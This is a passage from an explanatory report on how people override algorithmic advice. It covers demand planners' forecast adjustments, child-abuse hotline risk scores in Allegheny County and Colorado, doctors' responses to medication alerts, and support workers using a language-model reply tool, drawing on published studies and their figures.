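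This could explain part of the advantage of cuts over increases, but probably not all of it, because cuts were also more often in the right direction, and that doesn't depend on dividing by sales. A company that wants to know what adjustments are worth would do better to measure errors in units, or in the money that excess stock and shortages cost.

### Why planners make changes they don't need

Some changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspected planners of making them to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early, then tire and accept the rest. If that is common, a planner's override rate may depend partly on where their products come on the agenda. The pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

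Planners also tend to find a reason for every movement in sales, even random ones. Adjusting forecasts can then make them feel more in control of demand than they are. Psychologists have studied this effect in laboratories.

Optimism and pressure from colleagues seem to explain more of the harmful increases. Planners have to estimate the effect of promotions with sales and marketing staff who want the promotions to succeed. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 92% of product managers at a multinational thought company politics influenced their forecasts.

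When the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast in the period after a wrong-direction adjustment, they got the direction wrong again 33% of the time, and 43% of the time when the new adjustment was an increase. They should rarely have repeated the error if they had merely expected the right effect too early, for instance because a promotion took a month longer to raise sales.

The companies gave planners little chance to learn from these mistakes. Their software didn't reliably show whether past adjustments had improved accuracy. Three of the four systems let planners note their reasons, but planners did this so haphazardly that they couldn't later use the notes to explain their own changes.

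### Later studies and machine-learning forecasts

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Results varied considerably between data sets, so a manager can't assume that the gains at the three manufacturers would appear elsewhere.

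Better software doesn't seem to have removed the problem with increases. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million machine-learning forecasts of 2019 sales at a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and generally less accurate than the cuts. On average, the planners didn't improve accuracy. Size alone was therefore a poor guide to whether an override helped, even though large changes had done better at the four companies.

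Planners may also respond differently to a forecast because it comes from AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. The retailer's planners made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts, according to the study's abstract. In both the laboratory and the company, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI.

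McKinley and colleagues think people make larger adjustments to AI forecasts because they expect more from AI and are more disappointed by its errors. People did make smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, so they weren't simply hostile to it. The reported results don't show whether the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate. If overrides grow after a company introduces AI, that doesn't necessarily mean its planners have found more errors, since they may only be reacting more strongly to the same ones.

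Software could also make the planner's adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a language-model agent revise the initial forecast, using a restricted set of actions and giving evidence for each. This would create the record of reasons that the four companies lacked, and a company could calculate the value added by the agent's revisions just as it does for a planner's.

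### Limiting what planners can change

Forecasting researchers, including Fildes and Goodwin in *Against Your Better Judgment?*, have long advised companies to limit adjustments. But most evidence about limits comes from simulations. Fildes and colleagues set aside roughly the latest fifth of their data and calculated what would have happened if planners had never made the smaller half of their adjustments.

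Banning small changes wouldn't have reliably made forecasts more accurate. At the manufacturers, the mean error on lowered forecasts would have risen from 29.8% to 36.0%, because small cuts were usually in the right direction. On raised forecasts, the mean error would have risen slightly and the median error would have fallen slightly. The strongest case for discouraging small changes is therefore that they take up staff time.

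A ban on raising forecasts looks more promising. Across all the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners adjusted, it would have improved the mean error by about nine points, compared with the 3.6 points their adjustments actually achieved. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain at over 20 points, but that figure is an average over the lowered forecasts alone, while the 3.6 covers raised ones as well. The ban would also have prevented many useful increases, and Fildes and Goodwin accept that most companies couldn't realistically adopt it.

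A company could correct planners' changes automatically instead of banning them. Halving every change improved the manufacturers' raised forecasts but increased the mean error of their lowered ones from 29.8% to 49.3%, because planners were already cutting too little. A statistical model that estimated how much weight to give increases and cuts did better overall. It reduced the retailer's mean error on raised forecasts from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly better than the system alone. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who know about such corrections may put in less effort or exaggerate their changes to offset the corrections.

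*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports the field experiment that came closest to truly restricting planners' interventions. A large consumer-goods company randomly divided the 1,888 products it supplied to a Chinese online retailer into three groups. Machine learning forecast demand for the first group with no human intervention. Planners could intervene at the main steps for the second group and at every step for the third. The experiment lasted 50 weeks and involved 15 experienced planners, who didn't know about it.

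Full human involvement helped most when the company was forecasting far ahead and uncertainty was low, as with established products that had a long sales history. Leaving the algorithm alone worked best for short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. Revilla and colleagues had predicted this because people tend to see patterns in noise, especially when they have little history to go on. Their finding fits poorly with the car-parts experiment, in which merchants' overrides raised profit on growing products and lowered it on mature ones, although Revilla and colleagues measured forecast accuracy rather than profit. They also based their results on the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made demand unusual.

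## Child-abuse hotline workers who were shown wrong risk scores

Hotline workers who decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse may never learn whether they were right, unlike demand planners, who eventually see how much of a product sold. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, a software fault caused many risk scores to be displayed wrongly. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and checked whether workers departed from the tool more often when its score was wrong. Their evidence is mainly about whether people override in the right cases. A randomised trial in Colorado adds some evidence about whether human judgement improves on a risk tool on average.

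### The hotline and its score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker either *screens in* the report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or screens it out. The worker knows what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items in the family's records, including past welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a single score.

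According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the tool used one model to estimate each child's chance of removal from home and another to estimate the chance of a further report. It converted both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score any child in the report received on either model. The current version may differ, since a description by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) mentions only the chance that a judge will order a removal within two years.

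For most reports the tool gave a score but no recommendation, and the county didn't expect workers to follow the score every time. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Screening out a flagged report was clearly an override. For the other reports, researchers can only measure how closely decisions matched the score.

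### What the fault changed

When the tool looked up a family's records, some queries wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no history. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 reports covered 27,575 child records.

The same researchers later reworked the study with a somewhat different sample. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) gives counts for 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. Only 22% of the displayed scores matched the recalculated ones, while 53% were too low and 24% too high. Most of the errors were small, but 69% of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag appeared without one. Only 41 reports had a flag by mistake.

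### Workers picked up what the score had missed

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were much more likely to screen in a report for investigation if its displayed score was too low. If workers had simply followed the display, two reports that both showed a 13 would have had the same chance of an investigation, even if one should have shown an 18. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

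Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated these reports about as often as others with the same displayed score, except at the top of the scale. There, they screened out 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those with a mistaken flag. The 34% rate alone doesn't show whether workers could tell good flags from bad ones, but the higher rate for mistaken flags suggests that they could to some extent. However, if the group with mistaken flags was about as small as the 41 reports in the later sample, chance could easily explain the nine-point difference.

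Very few of the overrides can have corrected the fault. Combining the rates from the first version with the counts from the second suggests that about 18 of roughly 320 overrides were of miscalculated flags. This share doesn't measure how often workers were right to override, because a correctly calculated flag can still be wrong about a child.

Having to get a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged some useful overrides. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers were more likely to screen in a report with a mistaken flag than a similar report without one, and that the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance, but both fit the idea that some workers investigated a family because it was easier than asking permission not to.

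### Whether workers noticed the errors

Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault. Someone who never looked at the score and relied on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. To conclude that workers corrected the tool's errors while still using it, we need evidence that the scores influenced their decisions.

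In the month the tool arrived, workers began to screen in more of the reports that met the standard for a flag. The rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The flag can't explain the whole rise, because workers screened in these reports about equally often whether or not it appeared. Fogliato and colleagues note that most reports with missing flags still had fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

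It probably helped that the records system still showed the correct history when the tool's queries returned zero, and that many workers had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The better bail judges seemed to benefit from information their algorithm didn't use, whereas the hotline workers needed much information that the tool was supposed to have. Their success is therefore good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can spot the ordinary mistakes of a tool that is working properly.

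### What the recalculated score leaves out

The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it is still a prediction, and nobody knows how much danger each child was in. The agency decided whether to offer services only for families it had investigated. If workers wrongly screened out a child whose score was too low, the study has no record of what happened next.

Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the scoring error from other facts about the case, so the errors weren't random. Among reports with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. A low displayed score gives workers no reason to investigate more, so these families were probably at higher risk than the recalculated score indicated. Some of the workers' apparent skill at correcting errors may therefore be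 a response to obviously serious cases.

Timing could also make the workers look more skilled than they were. The researchers recalculated the scores later, when the records sometimes named a different person as the suspected abuser. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low partly because the worker had screened in the report. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the faulty queries did.

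### Senior workers followed the score less closely

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened reports before the tool was introduced. When reports had the same score and similar characteristics, senior workers were also far more likely to screen them in.

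These findings don't show which group made better decisions. Even the senior workers' override rate would depend on which decisions we counted. A worker who investigates readily will often go against low scores but seldom need permission to screen out a flagged report.

Fogliato and colleagues also looked at seven workers who had each handled at least 500 reports before the tool's introduction and at least 500 after it. Three of them made decisions that matched the score unusually closely even before they could see it, and this hardly changed afterwards. Those three workers may have relied on the same records as the tool.

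None of this evidence links each worker's override rate to what happened to the children, so we can't tell from it whether workers who overrode the scores more often did worse.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied which families' scores child-protection workers could see in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The figures here come from the paper's February 2026 version. The tool used family history, but no information about the new allegation, to predict a child's chance of entering foster care within two years. Teams of about five workers heard the allegation, checked the score if it was available, and agreed on whether to investigate.

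Children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although this estimate is just short of significance at the 5% level. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrowly significant. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear effect on further reports or removals from home.

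The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and in both groups high-scoring children were hardly more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones. So the teams didn't get these results by following the score, and anyone who measured adherence would have concluded that they were ignoring the tool.

But teams did get better at choosing which high scores to override. Children who scored 20 but were screened out went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, compared with only 0.1 when they could. Teams screened out these children about as often as before, so overriding the score at a similar rate seems to have left fewer children in danger. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

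Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left teams more time to consider how the new allegation fitted into it. Teams' notes became more likely to mention siblings, custody and recent changes. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

To estimate what the tool would have achieved alone, Grimon and Mills suppose that only the 30% of children with the highest scores were investigated. Where outcomes are missing, they make assumptions that favour the tool. For example, they assume that children whom workers investigated despite scores below this cutoff would have been no worse off without the investigation. Teams with the tool still did slightly better than this estimate unless investigations have implausibly large benefits, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore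 fairly good evidence for showing workers the score, but only weak evidence that using their own judgement as well works better than simply following the score.

The trial varied access to the score, not the right to override it, and the teams made decisions jointly, so we can't use it to compare workers who override often with those who don't. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also studies access, using a technical constraint that made a screening tool available for only some cases in a large American county.

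### Racial disparities in who gets investigated

An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be frightening and intrusive, so it matters whether overrides change which families are investigated. In Allegheny County, workers using the tool screened in for investigation 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of other reports. Both rates had been six points higher before the county adopted the tool, so the gap stayed at nine points. Human discretion made the outcome more equal by this measure, since Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points, if the tool had selected the reports with the highest displayed scores.

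However, workers had about 50% higher odds of screening in a report involving a Black child than another report with the *same score* and type of allegation. Both findings can be true when Black children have higher scores on average.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and half the children in group A have high scores, compared with 30% in group B. If workers investigate every high scorer and nobody else, as the tool recommends, the gap in investigation rates is 20 points. Suppose instead that they investigate 60% of high scorers and 35% of low scorers in group A, and 50% and 25% in group B. The total number of investigations is the same, but the gap falls to 15 points, even though workers treat group A more harshly at every score. The gap narrows because they give less weight to the score.

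Whether that is an improvement depends on why the scores differ, which investigation rates alone can't show. If people report Black families more readily for the same behaviour, those families will have longer records and higher scores, and departing from the scores could spare them unwarranted investigations. If some of the difference reflects real danger, departing from the scores could leave children unprotected. The 15-point estimate is also based on the scores the faulty tool displayed, so a working tool might have produced a different gap.

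Researchers also disagree about what the tool's introduction did. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect on racial disparities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, examined the same tool, and Grimon and Mills describe a later version of their study as finding that disparities fell, with less clear results for children's welfare. (Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool.)

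In Colorado, the workers' own judgement seemed to produce the largest racial gap. Without access to the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But following the score alone would have created other gaps, by leading teams to investigate more Hispanic and low-income children than they did.

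Grimon and Mills also checked hospital records for signs that investigating fewer low-scoring Black children had put those children at risk. They detected no increase in harm, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so they could easily have missed a real increase.

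## Doctors who dismiss medication alerts

Doctors can usually dismiss a medication alert with a click, whereas hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag. Doctors dismiss most alerts, and because many alerts are unhelpful, a very high override rate may be correct. Researchers have mainly studied whether doctors override in the right cases, by having clinicians check patients' records afterwards. One study also compares frequent overriders with less frequent ones, but it measures reviewers' opinions of the doctors' decisions rather than harm to patients.

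### What an alert does and what counts as an override

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against rules about dose, allergies, age, kidney function and the patient's other drugs, and shows a warning if it breaks one. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied clinics affiliated with two Boston hospitals. A doctor there who prescribed the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide to someone with badly reduced kidney function would see a link suggesting furosemide instead. Some alerts interrupt doctors until they respond, while passive alerts appear as text beside the order and need no response.

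An override normally means that the doctor goes ahead with the order unchanged, but software logs can miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 passive alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. According to the log, doctors overrode 200 alerts and heeded the other 182. But in 155 of those 182 cases (about 85%), the doctor dropped the order and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355.

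Logs can also record an override when the doctor follows the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, about 60% of these overrides followed at least part of the advice.

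Override rates and the quality of overrides both differ widely between studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, covers 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

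### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers usually agree on criteria and then apply them to each patient's record. Cho and colleagues' reviewers checked whether kidney function had been stable over six months, whether the patient had tolerated the drug before and whether the doctor had already tried a substitute. The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate is therefore an estimate of override precision.

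Most studies also report how closely the reviewers agreed, using a statistic called kappa. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table compares the two studies above with a study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Study | Alerts | Override rate | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
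| Kidney alerts, Boston clinics (Cho and colleagues) | 4,120 | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% | 0.93 |
| Five alert types, Boston intensive care | 24,231 | 88.5% | 2,448 | 81.6% | 0.89 |
| Emergency department, Seoul (Park and colleagues) | 39,286 | 92.9% (reviewed sample) | 355 | 96% | 0.28 |

The study with the lowest override rate also had the lowest share of appropriate overrides, but the comparison is rough because the reviewers used different criteria. In Boston's intensive care units, the fact that a patient already took the drug at home without recorded problems could help justify an override. Cho and colleagues' reviewers sometimes couldn't find evidence in the record for a doctor's claim that the patient had tolerated the drug. A high kappa shows that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right. In Seoul, the reviewers often disagreed about how the criteria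 applied and had to settle cases by discussion.

Whether overrides are appropriate also depends on the type of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, in the same three years as Cho and colleagues' study. Doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Even among the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, reviewers who checked eight overrides from each judged 68.2% appropriate. For the kidney alerts, fewer than one in three overrides were appropriate.

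### Why the same override rate can hide different amounts of harm

In a hypothetical example, two wards each produce 1,000 medication alerts a month, and the doctors on both override 900 of them. On ward A, 50 of the alerts are useful, and the doctors dismiss 10 of those. On ward B, 300 are useful, and the doctors dismiss 200. If one in ten dismissed useful alerts leads to an avoidable injury, ward A has one such injury a month and ward B has 20.

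All 100 alerts that ward B's doctors accepted were useful, but the doctors accepted too few. Their override precision is 78%, and ward A's is 99%. Both are well above 50%, the break-even point when the two kinds of error are equally bad. But if missing a useful warning is 19 times as bad as changing a prescription unnecessarily, the break-even point rises to 95%, and only ward A's overrides help.

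### When inappropriate overrides led to harm

The intensive care study in Boston followed patients after overrides to look for injuries from medication, called *adverse drug events*. Two pharmacists judged whether each override was appropriate, and reviewers who didn't know the pharmacists' verdicts judged whether the drug had caused harm. Among overrides where the patient received the drug, there were 16.5 possible or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

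This is good evidence that reviewers can identify the riskier overrides, but it doesn't show that following those alerts would have prevented the harm. Of the 56 adverse events, only four were definite. At least 36 involved a long QT interval, a finding on a heart tracing that indicates a risk of dangerous rhythms. The pharmacists had used patients' earlier QT intervals to judge some of the overrides. Patients whose interval was already long were probably more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an adverse event, whatever effect the new drug had.

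The reported rates also imply that about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists considered appropriate, because patients received the drug after far more appropriate overrides than inappropriate ones. A patient can be harmed even when the doctor's decision to accept a risk was reasonable.

Other studies also linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The review identified only seven adverse drug events, which were more likely when the override was inappropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) includes a study of dose alerts that found 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3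 per 100 appropriate ones.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* means that people stop giving alerts proper attention because they have seen too many irrelevant ones. If 95 of every 100 alerts are useless, reading them takes time and rarely changes the prescription. The doctor gets into the habit of dismissing alerts, including the five useful ones.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have alert fatigue, because they may have read each useless alert and correctly rejected it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, after adjusting for other causes, but nobody has yet validated this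 measure.

They also reason that fatigue is a more likely explanation when doctors override every type of alert at similarly high rates. Drug-allergy alerts seem to fit this pattern. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports an override rate of 98.9% for 101,492 alerts shown in 2023. The rate was still 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. But allergy records are often misleading. In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers looked at a small group of overrides involving potentially life-threatening allergies and judged 69% of them appropriate. The most common reason doctors gave was that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

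The Seoul doctors still distinguished between relevant and irrelevant alerts. They overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%). Because only 7% of all alerts were relevant, about 96% of the doctors' overrides were justified even though they dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts.

### What the override rate says about the tool

At the Boston intensive care units, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Carelessness can't easily explain that difference within the same units. About half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and those alerts were clinically unimportant. The hospital's previous software hadn't produced them. After a commercial system replaced it, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates for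 some types rose significantly.

Doctors rarely overrode the alerts for older patients, but reviewers judged 86% of these overrides inappropriate. A low override rate therefore didn't mean that the overrides were appropriate.

How forcefully the software presents an alert also affects how doctors respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The levels covered different problems, so the force of the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

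The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends that hospitals track override rates, along with users' feedback, to decide which alerts to delete or edit. But the rate can't show whether the alert or the doctor is at fault. In the Boston primary care studies, doctors overrode 78% of kidney alerts and 60% of interaction alerts. A hospital that deleted the alerts with the highest override rate would start with the kidney alerts, although reviewers agreed with the software on about 70% of the kidney overrides they checked.

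A dismissed alert can result from problems with workflow, education or staffing, rather than from a fault in the doctor or the alert. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found such cases when they used machine learning to suggest better rules for when alerts should appear, according to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024).

### What happens when hospitals remove or filter alerts

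The best evidence that fewer alerts can work better comes from a randomised trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The units switched to it one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare patients before and after each switch while allowing for changes over time. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations under the new system (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

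Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% combines the effects of removing low-value alerts in those units and introducing alerts in the other four. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that patients also had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff monitored patients better when a risky combination was unavoidable.

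Removing alerts can reduce overrides without improving doctors' decisions. One project used simple rules to switch off irrelevant alerts and adjust others, which cut overrides from 33.6 to 4.6 per 100 orders. A fall like that is almost automatic when doctors see fewer alerts. A hospital also needs to check whether dangerous prescriptions that the old alerts sometimes caught now get through. When another hospital stopped an alert about paused medications from interrupting doctors, reports of related safety problems didn't increase, although staff don't report every problem.

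Machine learning can make alerts rarer and more relevant. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes the use of MedAware, a commercial system, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

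The last figure probably means changes *per alert*. With so few alerts, eight times as many changes in total would require each alert to be about 800 times as likely to change a prescription. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) found that doctors on a hospital ward acted on 43% of MedAware's alerts, so they would have had to act on only about one in 1,900 of the older alerts. If the figure is per alert, the total number of changes fell by roughly 90%. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but a better acceptance rate alone can't show that. MedAware can also find problems that older rules miss. In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing software wouldn't have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

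The 2025 evaluation tested another machine-learning system, MedGuard, which produced alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Some of the resulting changes only added a missing diagnosis to the record, and the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many patients avoided harm.

Some proposed filters learn which alerts each prescriber tends to dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) says that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. These filters could worsen one effect of fatigue, because they may stop showing useful alerts that tired doctors habitually dismissed.

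Making alerts harder to override can also be dangerous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review in which most alerts were beneficial, describes one that nearly prevented doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

### Do doctors who override more make worse decisions?

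Cho and colleagues come closest to answering whether doctors who override more often perform better or worse. They looked at 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney alerts over three years. The 25 most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, and the others dismissed 78.9%. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the frequent overriders' sampled overrides appropriate, compared with 31.6% for the others. This difference in appropriateness could easily be due to chance.

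Groups with similar precision can still perform differently. These figures imply about 68 unjustified overrides per 100 alerts by the frequent overriders and 54 by the other group. The frequent overriders made 16 more overrides per 100 alerts, about 14 of them unjustified. If both groups received equally sound alerts, the frequent overriders made worse decisions by the reviewers' standard.

Among physicians, 29% of overrides by frequent overriders were appropriate, compared with 40% for other physicians. Among nurse practitioners, frequent overriders did slightly better than the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who overrode less often made clearly better decisions about the diabetes drug metformin (54% appropriate, compared with 21%), but this was one of ten comparisons by drug and profession, so it could be due to chance.

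The result also depends on the quality of these alerts. Reviewers thought the software was right in most of the kidney cases they checked, so extra overrides tended to be mistakes. In Seoul, where 93% of the alerts were irrelevant, a doctor who overrode more often might well have made better decisions.

None of these studies compares individual doctors' override rates with harm to their patients, and only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes. Differences between doctors' patients would complicate such a comparison. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had taken such painkillers before and about 4% of the time otherwise.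 They overrode 57% of the alerts in rheumatology and 4% in emergency care, perhaps largely because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs.

Harm is also too rare for researchers to judge most doctors individually. In the Boston intensive care units, there were about 3.4 possible or definite adverse events for every 100 overrides after which the patient received the drug. A doctor with 100 such overrides and an average risk could have anywhere from zero to seven events by chance. Researchers would need to pool data from many doctors with similar patients and alerts to find out whether the frequent overriders' patients suffered more harm.

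## Support agents and programmers who work with language models

Medication alerts appear only when an order breaks a rule. A language model can suggest the next sentence of a chat or the next line of code all day long, and people ignore most of what it offers. Customer-support staff who ignored fewer suggestions improved more after getting such a tool, which is some evidence on whether frequent overriders do worse. Programmers leave detailed records of what they reject, delete and interrupt, but researchers have barely connected those records to results. (Companies often call their support staff agents, but below "agent" means only software that carries out a task over many steps.)

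### A tool that suggested replies to customers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers for a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. The workers answered technical questions from American small-business owners by chat, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the November 2024 manuscript.

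The tool used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's developers trained the model further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. The tool showed workers suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could copy, edit or ignore. It made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic.

Workers got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Each needed a three-hour training session, which only two people gave, so colleagues on the same team often started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared workers who had just started using the tool with others who didn't yet have it. Problems solved per hour rose by 15%, with no clear change in customer satisfaction. Managers chose who went first, but the gain didn't shrink when the researchers compared workers by when their team first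 got access.

### Workers who followed more suggestions gained more

Workers counted as following a suggestion if they copied it or typed something very similar, even if they would have written nearly the same reply anyway. The measure excluded messages for which the tool made no suggestion. Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of the monthly figures ranged from 23% to 50%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted workers into five groups by how often they followed suggestions in the first month. Productivity rose by about 10% in the group that followed them least and by close to 25% in the group that followed them most, with gains increasing steadily in between. The pattern was clearer for speed than for the share of problems solved or customer satisfaction.

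These are gains over each worker's own earlier performance, so they don't show that frequent overriders were worse at the job. A worker who goes from 3.0 to 3.3 solved problems an hour gains 10% but still outperforms a colleague who gains 25% by going from 2.0 to 2.5. Among the hiring managers, by contrast, frequent overriders had worse results than their colleagues.

### Why following more might not bring larger gains

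Suppose Maya writes English slowly, so copying a suggestion saves her a lot of time, while Noah types fast and knows the products well. Maya follows half the suggestions and becomes 25% more productive, and Noah follows a fifth and becomes 10% more productive. If a manager made Noah follow half of them, he would probably still gain much less than Maya, because the suggestions he ignores are ones that wouldn't help him. Workers who followed the tool closely may also have been improving for other reasons, such as being more interested in learning the job.

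Differences in case mix are less of a worry because the company assigned chats to whoever was free. But adherence was not randomly assigned, and the researchers acknowledge that selection could explain the pattern.

Workers' later behaviour suggests that some of those who ignored the tool at first had underestimated it. The third of workers with the lowest initial adherence used fewer than 20% of suggestions at first, but within five months the share they used had grown by more than half. If they had ignored suggestions only because the tool didn't suit them, we would expect them to have kept ignoring them.

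However, the most skilled workers increased their adherence just as quickly, even though the tool didn't make them significantly more productive and slightly reduced the quality of their chats. People may follow more suggestions because doing so is easier than writing their own replies, so rising adherence is weak evidence that the suggestions help.

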